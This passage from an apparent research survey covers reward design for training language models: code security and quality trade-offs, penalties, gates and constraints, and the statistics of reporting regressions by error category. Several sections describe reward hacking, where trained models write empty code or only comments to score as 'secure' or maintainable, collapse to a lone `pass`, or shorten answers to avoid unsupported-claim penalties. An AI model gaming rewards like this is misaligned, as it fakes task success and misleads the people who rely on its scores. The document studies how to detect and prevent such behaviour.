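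In a wider comparison of 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, whether a technique appeared to help often depended on the measure. Of 29 techniques meant to improve security, 23 produced fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n did, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that both worked and passed security tests. All 22 efficiency techniques beat a single attempt on running time, but only 9 improved the score based on instruction counts.

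### Trade-offs in both directions

Earlier work on small models includes clear cases in which security improved while correctness fell. SafeCoder trains a model on pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs. Kadam reports that, compared with ordinary training on instructions, SafeCoder raised Phi-2's security score from 69.9 to 90.9 but lowered its correctness score on HumanEval from 48.3 to 46.1. An equal-weight average of the two would have risen from 59.1 to 68.5. Many developers would accept that exchange, but they would need to see both scores to decide. SafeCoder left the correctness of another model, StarCoder-1B, unchanged.

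Papers don't always make the trade-off between security and functionality clear. AutoSafeCoder, a multi-agent system, reduced the share of programs that Bandit flagged from 49% to 36%, while its HumanEval score fell from 90.85% to 87.80%. The drop is about 5 of the 164 problems, which might be noise, but the paper's abstract reported "no compromise in functionality".

A change that raises correctness can make code worse in other ways. Kadam reviews a study of prompts in which including worked examples was among the best ways to raise correctness but also added code smells, which are signs of poor design. Asking the model to act as a programmer who cares about maintainability reduced code smells but slightly lowered correctness.

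Pass rates can rise without an increase in security warnings. In another study, a feedback loop reduced the share of programs with Bandit warnings from 45% to 13% over ten rounds, and the pass rate rose from 36.7% to 46.6%. The loop rejected any revision that failed a test or lowered the program's overall quality score.

### Rewards that an empty program can win

A reward that counts only faults such as security flaws, complicated logic and badly named variables will give a high score to a program that does nothing, because such a program has none of them. Kadam cites a case in which effectively empty output scored 100% on a standard maintainability index.

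Reinforcement learning can teach a model to earn a reward for code quality or security without writing useful code. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) combines analyzer results with tests because, as Kadam explains, a policy rewarded for quality alone learned to write empty code or only comments. The PurpCode team, which developed a security training method, similarly found that models learn that "generating no code is always 'secure'".

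Bad code can also score well when developers remove a safeguard from a reward. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) trained a model to turn building regulations into outlines of programs. When the researchers removed the rewards for valid syntax and suitable length, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, writing either invalid definitions or a single function containing only `pass`, the Python statement that does nothing.

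Tests are the obvious protection, but writing them for thousands of varied tasks takes a lot of work. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each new program with the one the model wrote for the same task before training. Its method, SecCoderX, gives 2 points if a grader finds no vulnerability of the kind the task was designed to provoke. It gives 1 point if the program's length is between 30% below and 50% above the original's, and subtracts 2 if the program is less than half as long. A further score, from 0 to 1, measures how similar the two programs are in structure.

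Suppose the three parts simply add up, and a small security fix leaves the structure 90% similar.

| Program | Security | Length | Similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with a vulnerability | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Original with a small fix | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Empty | 2 | −2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If the reward included only the security part, the empty program would tie with the fixed one. The other two parts put the empty program last, below even the vulnerable original.

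Wu and colleagues judge models by a combined measure that weights the share of safe programs by whether they work. SecCoderX raised this measure by about 10% over the untrained models, while earlier methods often lowered it by 14% to 54%. Those methods had looked successful partly because people measured security alone. However, the guard on length and structure is only a substitute for testing, because a program can keep both and still have a new bug in one line.

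Kadam also trained the two Gemma models with a reward that required code to pass the tests and get a clean analyzer report. Maintainability issues fell well below the best-of-four level, and neither model did worse on the new programming contests. On HumanEval+, though, the larger model scored 88.3%, down from 96.1% for a single attempt before training.

### A security score that never varied

Adding a security term to the reward doesn't guarantee that it does anything. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a small model to solve competitive programming problems with the reward

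reward = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The security score came from Bandit. In a pilot evaluation with 20 prompts for each of four versions of the model, Bandit found no problems in any program, so the security score was always 1.0. This added 0.4 to every total and had no effect on how the programs ranked. If Bandit also found no problems during training, the model learned nothing from the security term.

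The constant made the totals look better. Three of the four versions passed no tests but still had an average reward of 0.40. The fourth passed at least one test on a single prompt and averaged 0.41.

A perfect score from Bandit may also say little about security, as the team's earlier benchmark of three other models suggests.

| Model | Valid syntax | No security findings | Passes all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
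| DeepSeek-6.7B | 83.4% | 96.3% | 14.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 48.9% | 99.5% | 7.6% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 20.2% | 99.7% | 1.3% |

The model that was worst at writing valid Python looked the most secure, probably because an analyzer can find little to flag in a program that doesn't parse. Measuring security only among working programs would avoid this misleading result, as would counting only programs that are both correct and secure.

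In the pilot, a cruder check that searches for suspicious patterns found more of them in code from the best version of the model. Sijwali and Saha attribute this to longer and more varied programs. The pilot used too few prompts to tell whether they are right, but the increase is another reason not to treat 1.0 as proof that security stayed the same.

### Better models and vendor warnings

Kadam compared thirteen current models and found that those that solved more problems tended to write more maintainable and secure code. The reverse might be expected if training for correctness usually damaged other qualities. The table shows how closely each measure followed the share of new contest problems that a model solved.

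| Measure | Correlation with problems solved |
|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per thousand lines | −0.96 |
| Security issues per thousand lines | −0.97 |
| Working and secure programs on BaxBench | 0.97 |
| Efficiency by instruction count | 0.22 |
| Efficiency by running time | 0.15 |

The BaxBench result partly follows from its definition, because a program has to work before it can count. The falling rate of security issues doesn't have that problem. Efficiency hardly improved with capability.

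This is evidence against the idea that correctness and quality generally diverge. But it comes from comparing finished models from different companies, each trained in many stages. One stage could have made security worse and a later one repaired it.

Sonar, which sells the analyzer SonarQube, has reported that a newer model passed more tests but produced more severe bugs. Kadam treats this report as grey literature, and Sonar has an obvious interest in persuading customers that AI-generated code needs inspection. The report could still be compatible with Kadam's results, because Kadam's own SonarQube counts don't weight issues by severity, so a model could have fewer issues but worse ones.

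The best models also often write code that works but is not secure. SusVibes gives coding agents tasks from real software projects and tests whether their code works and whether it is secure. For every frontier model that Kadam tested, the pass rate was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

A gap like this describes models at one point in time, so it isn't a regression. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks before training and 80 afterwards, and half of its working programs are insecure both times. The number of working but insecure programs rises from 20 to 40, which matters to anyone who deploys them, but a working program is no more likely to be insecure than before. To show that training made the code less secure, researchers would have to find that the insecure share of working programs had risen above half.

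### Training on tests alone

The clearest evidence would come from training a model with tests as its only reward and counting other errors before and after. Few experiments do this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), training on tests improved correctness, but the models still lost almost 60% of their score when solutions also had to be fast. Kadam cites another study in which 36.6% of the correct programs were slow when the model was rewarded only for passing tests, compared with 15.0% when the reward included speed. These figures show that training on tests alone leaves many correct programs slow, but they don't show that the training made programs slower.

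Simply adding running time to the reward doesn't solve this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the best such reward improved results on the stricter speed standard by 5% but reduced correctness by 8%, compared with a reward for passing the same tests. According to Kadam, the team later got much larger gains without losing correctness by timing programs more carefully and adapting GRPO.

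Zhan and colleagues measured three Qwen models before and after training them to repair programs containing one faulty line, with passing the tests as the only reward. They evaluated the models on 1,205 new faulty programs and on 1,512 correct programs that they asked the models to fix anyway.

| Measure | 4B before → after | 9B before → after | 27B before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs repaired | 36.5% → 55.1% | 41.2% → 63.9% | 72.9% → 76.3% |
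| Changed lines that the repair needed | 35.8% → 30.0% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 49.8% → 43.2% |
| Correct programs left alone | 30.6% → 19.3% | 36.6% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 26.9% |
| Correct programs broken | 19.3% → 17.8% | 18.7% → 11.4% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

All three models repaired more programs, but this improvement hid a regression in unnecessary changes. A smaller share of their changes was needed, and they more often wrongly identified faults in correct code. The fall in the second row is especially strong evidence because an edit that fails to repair the fault scores zero on that measure, so more successful repairs should have raised it.

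On smaller tasks, the worst kind of unnecessary change, one that breaks a correct program, became less common after training. On larger tasks, it became more common. When the 27B model worked as an agent on software projects whose bug someone had already fixed, it broke 11.0% of them before training and 13.1% after.

Some of these changes may be noise. Zhan and colleagues repeated the 4B training three times with their own improved method, and the share of correct programs left alone had a standard deviation of 5.8 points. By that standard, the 4-point fall in the largest model could be chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for a fall in all three models.

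The improved method adds a score for making every necessary change and no others. It gives this score a third of the weight and normalizes it separately from the test result, as GDPO does. The 4B model then repaired 55.3% of faulty programs, about the same as with tests alone. It left 48.0% of correct programs untouched, up from 19.3%, and broke 13.5%. Here, adding the missing measure to a weighted sum was enough to reverse the regression.

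## Should a serious error cancel the reward or only lower it?

Zhan and colleagues reversed a regression in code repair by adding one more term to a weighted sum. In MedAgent-R1, an added term also did much of the work, but fabricated claims fell below 5% only with a gate. A developer who wants to protect a category, such as unsupported claims, can choose among these methods:

- A penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each error.
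- A gate sets the reward to zero if the answer contains the error.
- A constraint limits how often the error may occur on average, and the training program adjusts the penalty until the policy keeps to the limit.

In the earlier example, an answer scores 0.9 despite an invented fact, and an honest but less complete answer scores 0.6. With a penalty of 0.2, the answer with the invented fact still wins by 0.7 to 0.6. A penalty above 0.3 reverses the order, but the size needed depends on how much the error helps the rest of the score, which differs from prompt to prompt. A gate cancels the reward for the invented fact, so the honest answer wins however large the gap is.

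A gate that cancels the reward for any invented fact works badly when every answer in a GRPO group contains one. All the answers get zero, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even if one answer has one invented fact and another has six. A penalty for each error would still score the answer with one invented fact higher.

The difference between a penalty and a gate isn't always sharp. In the standard rubric formula that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sets out, a penalty is a criterion with a negative weight, and the reward can't drop below zero. A large penalty can therefore cancel a weak answer's whole reward, as a gate would, and further errors then lower it no more. ProRubric combines gates with a sum by grouping some criteria so that a group adds to the reward only if all its criteria are met.

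Some methods cancel the reward only for failures on certain criteria. *CARE* (2026) does so if an answer violates any criterion written to stop a known exploit, but still adds up the scores on ordinary criteria. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train models to answer questions about images and give no reward if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Their models averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 tests than models rewarded only for correct final answers, but the team also made several other changes and didn't test this rule separately.

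### Setting a floor

With a constraint, the developer chooses a floor for each protected category. The goal is then to

maximize the average total, subject to: pass rate in category k ≥ floor for category k, for every protected k

The usual way to pursue this goal is to subtract a penalty whose size, called a multiplier and written λ, changes during training. For one protected category,

reward = total − λ × (1 if the answer contains the error, otherwise 0)

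new λ = old λ + step size × (floor − pass rate), but never below 0

Suppose the floor is 0.90, the step size is 0.5 and λ starts at 0.10. The last two columns show what happens to the answers that score 0.9 and 0.6.

| Round | Pass rate | New λ | Reward with invented fact | Reward without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
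| 3 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The multiplier rises while the pass rate is below the floor and starts to fall once the pass rate is above it. After two rounds, the multiplier is large enough that inventing a fact no longer raises the total reward, so the developer does not have to guess that the penalty should exceed 0.3.

The multiplier falls whenever the policy does better than required, so the policy may drift down to the floor. For example, a model that makes unsupported claims in 3% of answers could get worse under a limit of 10%. To prevent this, the developer has to set the floor at least as high as the base model's pass rate. The floor also applies to an average, so errors can still be concentrated in one kind of prompt, such as questions about drug doses.

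Constraints entered language-model training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between answers. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF in 2023. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that Safe RLHF trains a separate cost model on judgments of which answer is less safe. The method limits the average cost because a limit on every possible answer would be too hard to enforce. Constrained RLHF, which Moskovitz and colleagues also introduced in 2023, sets thresholds on the separate parts of a composite reward.

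Later work tries to make the limits more dependable. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the usual guarantees for changing multipliers hold only for an average over policies, which nobody can compute for a large model. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train against a deliberately strict limit and then test the finished model, allowing for sampling error. For example, 8 errors in 100 test answers would not show that a model meets a 10% limit, because its true error rate could plausibly be 13%.

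### Penalties, gates and constraints in one experiment

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) compared all three approaches on simulated driving. The test score is a gate. It averages qualities such as progress and comfort, but drops to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light. The team trained a 3-billion-parameter model separately on this score, on each of four weighted sums, and with a 99% floor on compliance with each rule except the one about lights, which the model almost always obeyed.

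| Reward | Stays in drivable area | No at-fault collision | Progress | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.789 | 0.953 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Gate | 0.800 | 0.897 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Best weighted sum | 0.765 | 0.932 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constraints | 0.928 | 0.957 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

The model trained directly on the test score had a lower test score after training than before. On a harder set of scenes, the constrained model scored 0.516 and the gated model scored 0.381, compared with 0.444 before training.

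Girgis and colleagues say the problem is that the gate removes the training signal whenever the car breaks a rule. That may be only part of the reason, because the model already followed each rule in most scenes. When every attempt in a group passes the gate, GRPO ranks the attempts only on the remaining qualities, including progress, so it can favor driving closer and closer to a collision. The gated model did make more progress and cause more collisions.

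The constraints didn't fully work either. The car stayed in the drivable area in only 93% of test scenes, below the required 99%, and it made less progress than before training.

Crowding out also affects constraints. If the program adds up the rewards before normalizing them, raising one multiplier also changes the influence of every other reward. Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, avoids this. This change raised the constrained model's test score from 0.743 to 0.774.

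The team also trained models on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers while setting minimum levels for correctness and format. At 7 billion parameters, the constrained model got 88.7% right, compared with 76.8% for a GDPO model. The GDPO model's answers were half as long, so brevity had apparently outweighed correctness in its summed reward.

### Rewarding support, coverage or both

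A reward for avoiding unsupported claims can teach a model to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, measured this by training Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts, half of them with a source document. They changed only the reward, which they built from these parts:

- G, for grounding, is 1 if no sentence is unsupported or contradicted, and otherwise 0.
- C, for coverage, is 0.8 × the share of required points covered. Once an answer covers them all, it earns up to 0.2 more for optional points.
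- R, for relevance, is 1 if a grader prefers the answer to one from the base model, and otherwise 0.
- F is the number of supported sentences.

Two language models wrote a list of points for each question and a third merged the lists. The team then compared five rewards:

- grounding only: G
- grounding with general signs of a rich answer: G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × R
- grounding and coverage: 0.5G + 0.5C
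- soft mixture: 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R
- coverage only: C

Take three answers to a question with no optional points, and leave R aside. The last column is a gate on coverage, for comparison.

| Answer | G | C | 0.5G + 0.4C | G × C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All required points, one unsupported sentence | 0 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0 |
| A quarter of the points, all supported | 1 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.2 |
| All required points, all supported | 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.8 |

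Grounding alone gives the thin answer the maximum reward, so the policy can't gain anything by adding detail. The soft mixture also scores the thin answer above a full answer with an error, but it gives the highest reward to an answer that is both full and supported.

In the results below, grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentence. It and coverage are averages over four tests.

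| Reward | Grounding | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Grounding with general signs | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Grounding and coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Soft mixture | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
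| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

Training on either quality alone improved that quality but damaged the other. The soft mixture improved both, though it improved grounding much less than the grounding-only reward. Its grounding score rose from 0.214 to 0.273, which is about three times the standard error on 1,024 test questions, but another training run might give a different figure.

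The average overstates how much the grounding-only reward reduced coverage. About 70% of the drop came from one test, in which the model writes about people from memory. Coverage on that test collapsed under every reward, including the coverage-only reward. The trade-off is clearer on the test that supplies a document, where the grounding-only reward raised grounding from 0.44 to 0.81 and lowered coverage from 0.60 to 0.43. On the same test, the soft mixture reached 0.58 for grounding and 0.75 for coverage.

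The last two columns test whether the training carries over to other tasks. CL-bench checks answers against task-specific checklists, and the creative-writing score is how often a grader preferred the model's text to another model's. The coverage-only model did best on both, while the grounding-only model did worse than the base model. This is natural, since the coverage-only model was trained to cover checklists and fiction rarely needs support from a source. The mixture's gain in creative writing is probably due partly to R, which rewards being preferred, since the version without R scored below the base model.

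A replication with a DeepSeek model of 8 billion parameters gave the same pattern. Grounding only raised grounding from 0.206 to about 0.50 and cut coverage from 0.364 to about 0.2, and the CL-bench score fell from 0.064 to about 0.02. The soft mixture scored 0.382 for grounding, 0.461 for coverage and 0.095 on CL-bench. (The paper's detailed results don't quite match its main table, apparently because two rows are swapped and the mixture's figures differ, but the mixture beats the base model on grounding and coverage in both.)

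The simple sum of grounding and coverage scored higher than the mixture on grounding (0.499) and almost the same on coverage (0.457). It matched the grounding-only reward on grounding, with at least twice the coverage. In creative writing, however, it scored below the base model.

### Fewer errors because there is less to read

In early runs with the DeepSeek model, the grounding-only reward made answers shrink sharply within a few steps, so Wang and colleagues added a penalty for very short answers. *SARGO* (2026) shows what can happen without such a safeguard. In it, Li, Zhang and colleagues train models to describe images without mentioning objects that aren't there.

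Their reward uses two soft gates, which multiply by a number between 0 and 1 instead of switching the reward on or off. The first reduces the credit for accuracy if a description covers fewer real objects than the original model's did:

coverage gate = 1 − (coverage lost / original coverage)

If the original description mentioned eight of ten objects and the new one mentions six, the first gate is 0.75. The second gate multiplies the whole reward and falls when a description is repetitive or shorter than 35% of the original. For example, if the original had 100 words, a 20-word description keeps at most about 35% of its reward.

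The team removed one part at a time from the reward for Qwen3-VL-4B:

| Reward | Mentioned objects not in the image | Coverage of real objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.0% | 74.2% |
| Full reward | 3.9% | 76.2% |
| Without the length and repetition gate | 1.7% | 58.0% |
| Without the coverage gate | 4.1% | 69.8% |
| Without the separate coverage term | 4.1% | 62.3% |
| Without the accuracy term | 5.6% | 77.2% |

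Anyone who looked only at the error rate would choose the model trained without the length gate. That model has the lowest rate, but only because its descriptions are extremely short and contain little of use.

The reward accounts for only part of the full method's result. SARGO also adjusts how strongly training reinforces each word, based on how well the image supports it. With the same reward but ordinary GRPO, 7.2% of mentioned objects weren't in the image, and coverage was lower, at 71.5%.

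### Penalties that depend on performance or harm

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, describes a penalty that grows as answers improve:

reward = task score − λ × (weighted share of claims that are false or uncertain)

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (task score − 0.85)))

The penalty for false claims is multiplied by 0.01 at a task score of 0.75, by 0.5 at 0.85 and by 0.99 at 0.95. The aim is to let the model learn medicine before penalizing its mistakes, since an early penalty may just teach it to say little. This is nearly the opposite of a gate, because false claims in a weak answer barely lower the reward.

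The formula can also penalize improvement. If a fifth of an answer's claims are false, raising its task score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the reward from about 0.78 to 0.72, because the penalty grows faster than the score. This can happen whenever more than 8% of the claims are false.

Even so, compared with training without the penalty, training with it cut the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45% and of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced false claims by about as much but lowered the HealthBench score sharply. The fixed version also counted claims more crudely, so the changing multiplier may not explain the difference.

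A fixed penalty worked well for Hui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *KuaFu*, a Tencent system that answers questions about users' past behavior. They weighted errors by harm and added a bonus for completeness. Fabrication, weighted 0.45, fell from 33.5% of answers to 4.5%. False reports that something was absent, weighted only 0.07, rose by 1.5 percentage points, and human raters found nearly the same rise. The team expected and reported this tradeoff. The share of complete answers stayed at about 91.5%.

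### Why gates work in some settings

One possible reason is how often the policy already passes the gate. If 2% of its answers to a prompt pass, a group of eight contains no passing answer 85% of the time, and the policy learns nothing from that group. With a 20% pass rate, this happens 17% of the time, and with a 60% pass rate, less than 0.1% of the time. After MedAgent-R1's initial imitation training on well-supported examples, 16.5% of its claims were fabricated. If errors were independent, a summary with three claims would have passed about 58% of the time.

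Rarity doesn't explain every failure. Only 21% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully supported before training, yet the grounding-only reward nearly doubled that share. That reward failed because an answer that said little could still earn it in full. In MedAgent-R1, by contrast, an empty response earns nothing for accuracy, because the gate multiplies a reward for the correct answer.

It therefore matters what the policy can earn once it passes the gate. The grounding-only reward offers nothing further after the gate, so its failure is weak evidence about gates that the policy must pass to earn a reward for coverage. Wang and colleagues write that multiplying coverage by grounding also transfers poorly to other tasks, but they give no figures for that version. Rewarding coverage may not be enough either. In SARGO, descriptions became extremely short without the length gate, even though the reward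 still included both coverage terms.

Grader mistakes also make an all-or-nothing gate harder for long answers to pass. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims. An answer with three supported claims then fails the gate 9% of the time, but one with 16 fails 39% of the time. Even a policy that made only supported claims would earn more reward by writing less. This could be part of why a gate suited MedAgent-R1's short evidence summaries, and it is a reason to be careful with gates on long reports.

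Researchers could settle this by training the same base model separately with a fixed penalty, a gate and a constraint, each with and without a reward for coverage. They would start from versions that pass the gate about 5%, 30% and 70% of the time, and repeat every run on short and long answers. Since a large penalty can look better than a gate just because it is stricter, they would adjust each method until unsupported claims were equally common, then compare coverage. Graders not used in training would count the unsupported claims, and people would check a sample.

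If gates failed only from the 5% start, the remedy would be more imitation training first. If they failed from every start unless the reward included coverage, silence would be the main problem. If they failed mostly on long answers, even with coverage in the reward, the researchers could repeat those runs with a more accurate grader to see whether false rejections had caused the failures.

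## Testing and reporting results by error category

To enforce a limit on unsupported claims, a developer has to measure how often they occur and distinguish a real rise from chance variation. If the developer also publishes those measurements, people outside the company can look for hidden regressions, though category scores have problems of their own.

### The case for publishing every category

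*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) argues that overall scores make it hard to predict how a system will perform in a particular situation. One program that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall, but it got 34.5% of women with darker skin wrong and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Another program was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, yet it missed several cancers that all six found. A clinic that knows this has a reason to use the program alongside a radiologist rather than as a replacement.

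Readers also can't reweight a total to match their own priorities. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, weights every test equally, so a test about sports counts as much as one about cause and effect. In the invented example with four categories, the developer saw the total rise by 0.075. A hospital might put half the weight on unsupported claims, 0.2 each on coverage and instructions, and 0.1 on organization. With those weights, the same training run lowers the total by 0.09, but the hospital needs the four separate scores to calculate this.

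Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break results down by features likely to affect performance, explain how they combined scores, and design tests that vary those features systematically. They also want researchers to publish the result for every test case. That may be the most useful step, because outsiders could then check for kinds of error that the developer never considered. Few researchers did this when the paper was written, and it cites a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Releasing the data takes work that earns little credit, and many researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems.

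### Why category scores can mislead

Splitting a test set leaves fewer prompts in each category. If a category applies to one prompt in ten, its margin of error is about three times as wide as it would be with the full set.

Categories also overlap. An invented drug dose is an unsupported claim, a factual error and a safety problem, so one change in a model can look like three regressions. Anyone who checks enough categories will find one that seems to have got worse or improved, and can invent an explanation afterwards.

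Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend using large and varied test sets, correcting for multiple comparisons, and choosing the important features in advance where possible. They also warn that labeling every test case can take a lot of work.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an update raises the share of answers with an unsupported claim from 5% to 8%. To have a good chance of noticing, a developer needs

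cases per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The result is 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,055 cases for each version of the model.

With only 100 cases per version, the typical result would be 5 failures before and 8 after. The 95% interval for the change would then run from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 10. The developer could truthfully report no significant change, even though the failure rate might have tripled.

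The 1,055 cases also have to be independent. Answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, 1,000 answers, ten to each of 100 prompts, give only about as much information as 182 answers to different prompts.

A bigger test doesn't correct a biased grader. When Yun and colleagues changed the grader for their revised summaries, some results moved by about 3 points, as much as the whole rise in this example.

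### Testing twenty categories at once

If a developer runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and nothing has really changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in either direction is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The developer then tests each of the 20 categories at 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 3.02, and the developer needs about 2,000 cases per version instead of 1,055. The correction still works if categories overlap, but it is stricter than necessary.

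Without a correction, picking out the worst category exaggerates the problem. Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in all 20 categories, before and after the update, and the developer tests 1,055 cases in each category both times. By chance alone, the failure rate in the worst category will typically seem to have risen by about 1.8 percentage points, more than a third of the true rate. The rate in the best category will typically seem to have fallen by the same amount.

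A developer can avoid many of the extra test cases by naming a few important categories in advance and treating the others as exploratory. With three main categories, the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement to only about 1,400 cases. Another option is to screen all 20 categories at the ordinary significance level and use fresh prompts to retest any that are flagged. A category that hasn't changed then has only a 0.25% chance of being flagged twice. But a real rise from 5% to 8% must also be detected twice, which happens only 64% of the time if each test has 80% power.

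### Comparing answers to the same prompts

The figure of 1,055 is based on the assumption that the two versions' failures are independent. But when both versions answer the same prompts, they often fail on the same ones, and those prompts can't show which version is worse. A paired test leaves them out and compares the number of prompts that only the new version fails with the number that only the old one fails.

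Suppose the update breaks 4% of the answers and fixes 1%, so failures again rise from 5% to 8%. A paired test can detect this with about 430 prompts. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed.

Paired results also show the gains and losses that a net change hides. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model before and after training on 160,800 pairs of answers, in which people had marked the one they preferred. The model agreed with people's preferences on 57% of pairs before training and 74% after. But 8% of all pairs went from right to wrong, so about a quarter must have gone from wrong to right.

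Some of that 8% may be human labeling mistakes. When GPT-4-turbo judged the pairs, it agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both times, but on only 34% of those it got wrong both times. So someone has to read a sample of the broken cases before calling them regressions.

### Showing that a loss is small enough

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing changed, which favors a developer with a small test set. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least some margin, and the developer needs enough evidence to reject that assumption. The developer sets the margin in advance and checks whether the whole 95% interval for the loss in performance lies below it. Vosoughi and colleagues used this rule for false alarms in checking X-ray reports.

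Small margins require many prompts. The table gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing if the true failure rate stays at 5%. The last column assumes that the update breaks 2% of answers and fixes another 2%.

| Largest acceptable rise in failures | Different prompts for each version | Same prompts for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 830 per version | 350 |
| 2 points | 1,860 per version | 780 |
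| 1 point | 7,450 per version | 3,140 |

A developer might require a model to pass in all 20 categories before release. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because a model that is too much worse in any category still has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that category's test. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, an unchanged model passes all 20 only about 1% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,900 cases per version in every category, assuming a 3-point margin and different prompts for each version. It therefore makes sense to require a pass only for a few serious kinds of error.

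### Does a labeled score measure what it names?

All these calculations assume that a score called "unsupported claims" measures unsupported claims. ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, is useful for testing such labels because it gives each answer 19 named scores before combining them into one.

In an informal audit, one researcher checked whether each score ranked pairs of answers correctly. The first test used 800 pairs in which people had chosen the more helpful or the less harmful answer. The second used pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, in which the two answers' ratings differed by at least 2 points out of 4 on one quality and by at most 1 point on the others. The table covers the five scores whose names match HelpSteer2's ratings.

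| Score | Agrees with people's overall choice | Agrees when mainly this quality differs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The first column makes the scores look worse than useless, but it is a poor test. A good measure of verbosity has no reason to predict which answer people prefer. Even a good measure of helpfulness could fall below 50% if many people chose the less harmful answer because it declined to help. The second column is a fairer test, and the verbosity score does very well on it. (The complexity figure comes from only 35 pairs.)

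The results for helpfulness and correctness are less encouraging. Across 1,600 answers, the two scores had a correlation of 0.94, so reporting them separately adds little information. On the 200 pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, the helpfulness score picked the more helpful answer 67% of the time, while four other scores did so 71% or 72% of the time. That gap could be due to chance, but a score that specifically measured helpfulness should have done clearly better than the others.

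Some of the audit's other labels, such as "engagement" and "harmlessness", don't match the names that ArmoRM's developers gave its outputs, so those results are hard to interpret. The audit's method is still worth copying. A developer who wants to report unsupported claims as a separate category can add one such claim to each of several hundred good answers, then check that the score for unsupported claims falls while the other scores barely change.

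### What a usable report would contain

The invented example from the background section can illustrate such a report. Suppose the developer set the largest acceptable losses before testing both versions of the model on the same 1,000 prompts.

| Category | Weight in reward | Severity of a failure | Pass rate before → after | Change in points (95% interval) | Largest acceptable loss | Measure held out of training? |
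|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the needed content | 0.4 | Moderate | 60% → 75% | +15 (+11 to +19) | 3 | No |
| Follows the instructions | 0.3 | Minor | 50% → 65% | +15 (+11 to +19) | 3 | No |
| Is clearly organized | 0.2 | Minor | 70% → 70% | 0 (−4 to +4) | 3 | No |
| Makes no unsupported claim | 0.1 | Serious | 90% → 60% | −30 (−34 to −26) | 1 | Yes |

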